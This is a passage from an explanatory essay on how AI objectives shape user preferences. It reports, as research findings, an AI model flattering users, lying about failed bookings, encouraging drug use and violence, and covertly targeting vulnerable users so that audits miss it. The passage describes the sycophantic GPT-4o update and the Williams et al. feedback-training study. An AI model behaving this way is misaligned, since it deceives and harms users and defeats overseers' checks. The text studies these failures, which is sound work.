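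Even with perfect knowledge of everyone's preferences, a person would still have to decide which changes to those preferences are legitimate. The mathematics can show only what each objective rewards. Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out that the same influence can seem desirable if the story changes and the numbers stay the same. If the system got Bob to exercise, for example, many people would favor the preferences Bob has afterward.

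### Chatbots trained on approval

Developers usually train chatbots on people's ratings of the chatbots' answers. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare this to an objective based on the preferences people end up with, because raters judge an answer after reading it. If flattery persuades a rater to approve of an answer, training rewards that answer.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it said that the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). OpenAI had said earlier that it "focused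 too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025).

OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, but users in A/B tests liked it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change its training and instructions to steer the model away from flattery, and to add safeguards for honesty. If OpenAI's own diagnosis is right, the update is an example of a myopic objective causing undesirable influence, and the flattering version did well in the A/B tests because they measured the same kind of immediate approval that the objective rewarded.

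Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what such training can lead to. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to be safe. Language models played the users and rated the replies. After each round, further training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

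Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to tell users it had booked their tickets, because they couldn't see the error and gave bad ratings when they heard about it. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged drug use or violence if the user seemed to want encouragement. When users were undecided about doing something harmful and would give better ratings after doing it, the chatbot left out the risks. Williams and colleagues admit this last set-up is unrealistic.

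In another version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users were vulnerable, meaning that they rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Such targeting earns the highest total reward, because each group gets the reply it rates best. It is also hard to detect, since an auditor who reads 50 conversations at random has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original.

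Two remedies worked only partly. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying and started talking users out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

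These conversations were only one or two turns long, so manipulation didn't require a long horizon. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harm did not increase much. They expect better long-horizon methods to make manipulation more effective. They did not test real users, which would have been expensive and raised ethical problems, so the experiments can't show how often ordinary ratings would reward manipulation. The 2% result suggests that such ratings wouldn't have to be common for a system to learn it.

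### Training for well-being

If immediate approval is the wrong goal, developers could train chatbots on how people fare later. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that every provider should offer at least one optional mode trained this way. Its training would reward outcomes such as less regret and steady progress towards a person's goals. Users would choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. A coach would have to explain its objections, and the user could overrule it.

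Such outcomes arrive late and have many causes, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge. If someone asks for advice about leaving a job and is content six months later, the advice may have had little to do with it. The chatbot may also have influenced how the person judges the decision. A system trained to reduce regret can give better advice, or it can spend the next six months assuring people that they chose well. The second strategy exploits the preferences people have when the outcome is measured, just as flattery exploits a rater. Outcomes that don't depend on the person's opinion, such as whether they found another job, are harder to manipulate but leave out much of what people care about.

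Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, propose recording conversations over long periods along with measures of loneliness, dependence, beliefs and well-being. A steady increase in mentions of depressive thoughts over several months could be a warning that no single conversation would reveal. The researchers call for using these measurements to detect problems early and to guide training.

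Researchers have already run studies lasting three to twelve weeks. One four-week randomised trial tracked ChatGPT users' loneliness and contact with other people. Mitchell and colleagues note that participants drop out, volunteers may differ from other users, and people may behave differently when they know researchers are reading their conversations. Estimating a person's state from their messages would avoid repeated questionnaires, but Mitchell and colleagues consider such estimates weak approximations unless researchers validate them properly.

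Like any surrogate, these measurements become less reliable once developers train a system to improve them. A developer could train on some measures and keep others for evaluation. But if the developer then compared many chatbots on the evaluation measures and released the one that scored best, that selection would be another outer loop, and it could favour a chatbot that had learned to influence those measures too.

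### Letting people set the objective

A feed can also base part of its objective on readers' direct instructions, alongside their clicks. A reader might choose chronological order, ask for less gossip or set a limit on daily use. If a reader limited the news app to one gossip story a day, it would have much less opportunity to create a taste for gossip.

Controls still don't settle which of a person's conflicting wishes a system should follow. In another example from Carroll, Foote and colleagues, Alice tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, but later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Whether the assistant obeys at once or refuses, it overrides one of her wishes. A waiting period before a change takes effect would be a compromise, because it would give a passing craving time to fade while still allowing a lasting change of mind.

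Switching off a recommender also doesn't undo its earlier effects, as the experiment on X showed. If a recommender's score depends on total clicks, it can raise that score by showing stories that lead readers to loosen their own limits. A developer could remove this incentive by calculating the score as if each reader had kept their original limit. Changing a reader's mind about the limit would then no longer raise the score, but the score also wouldn't reward serving a reader who had good reasons to change it.
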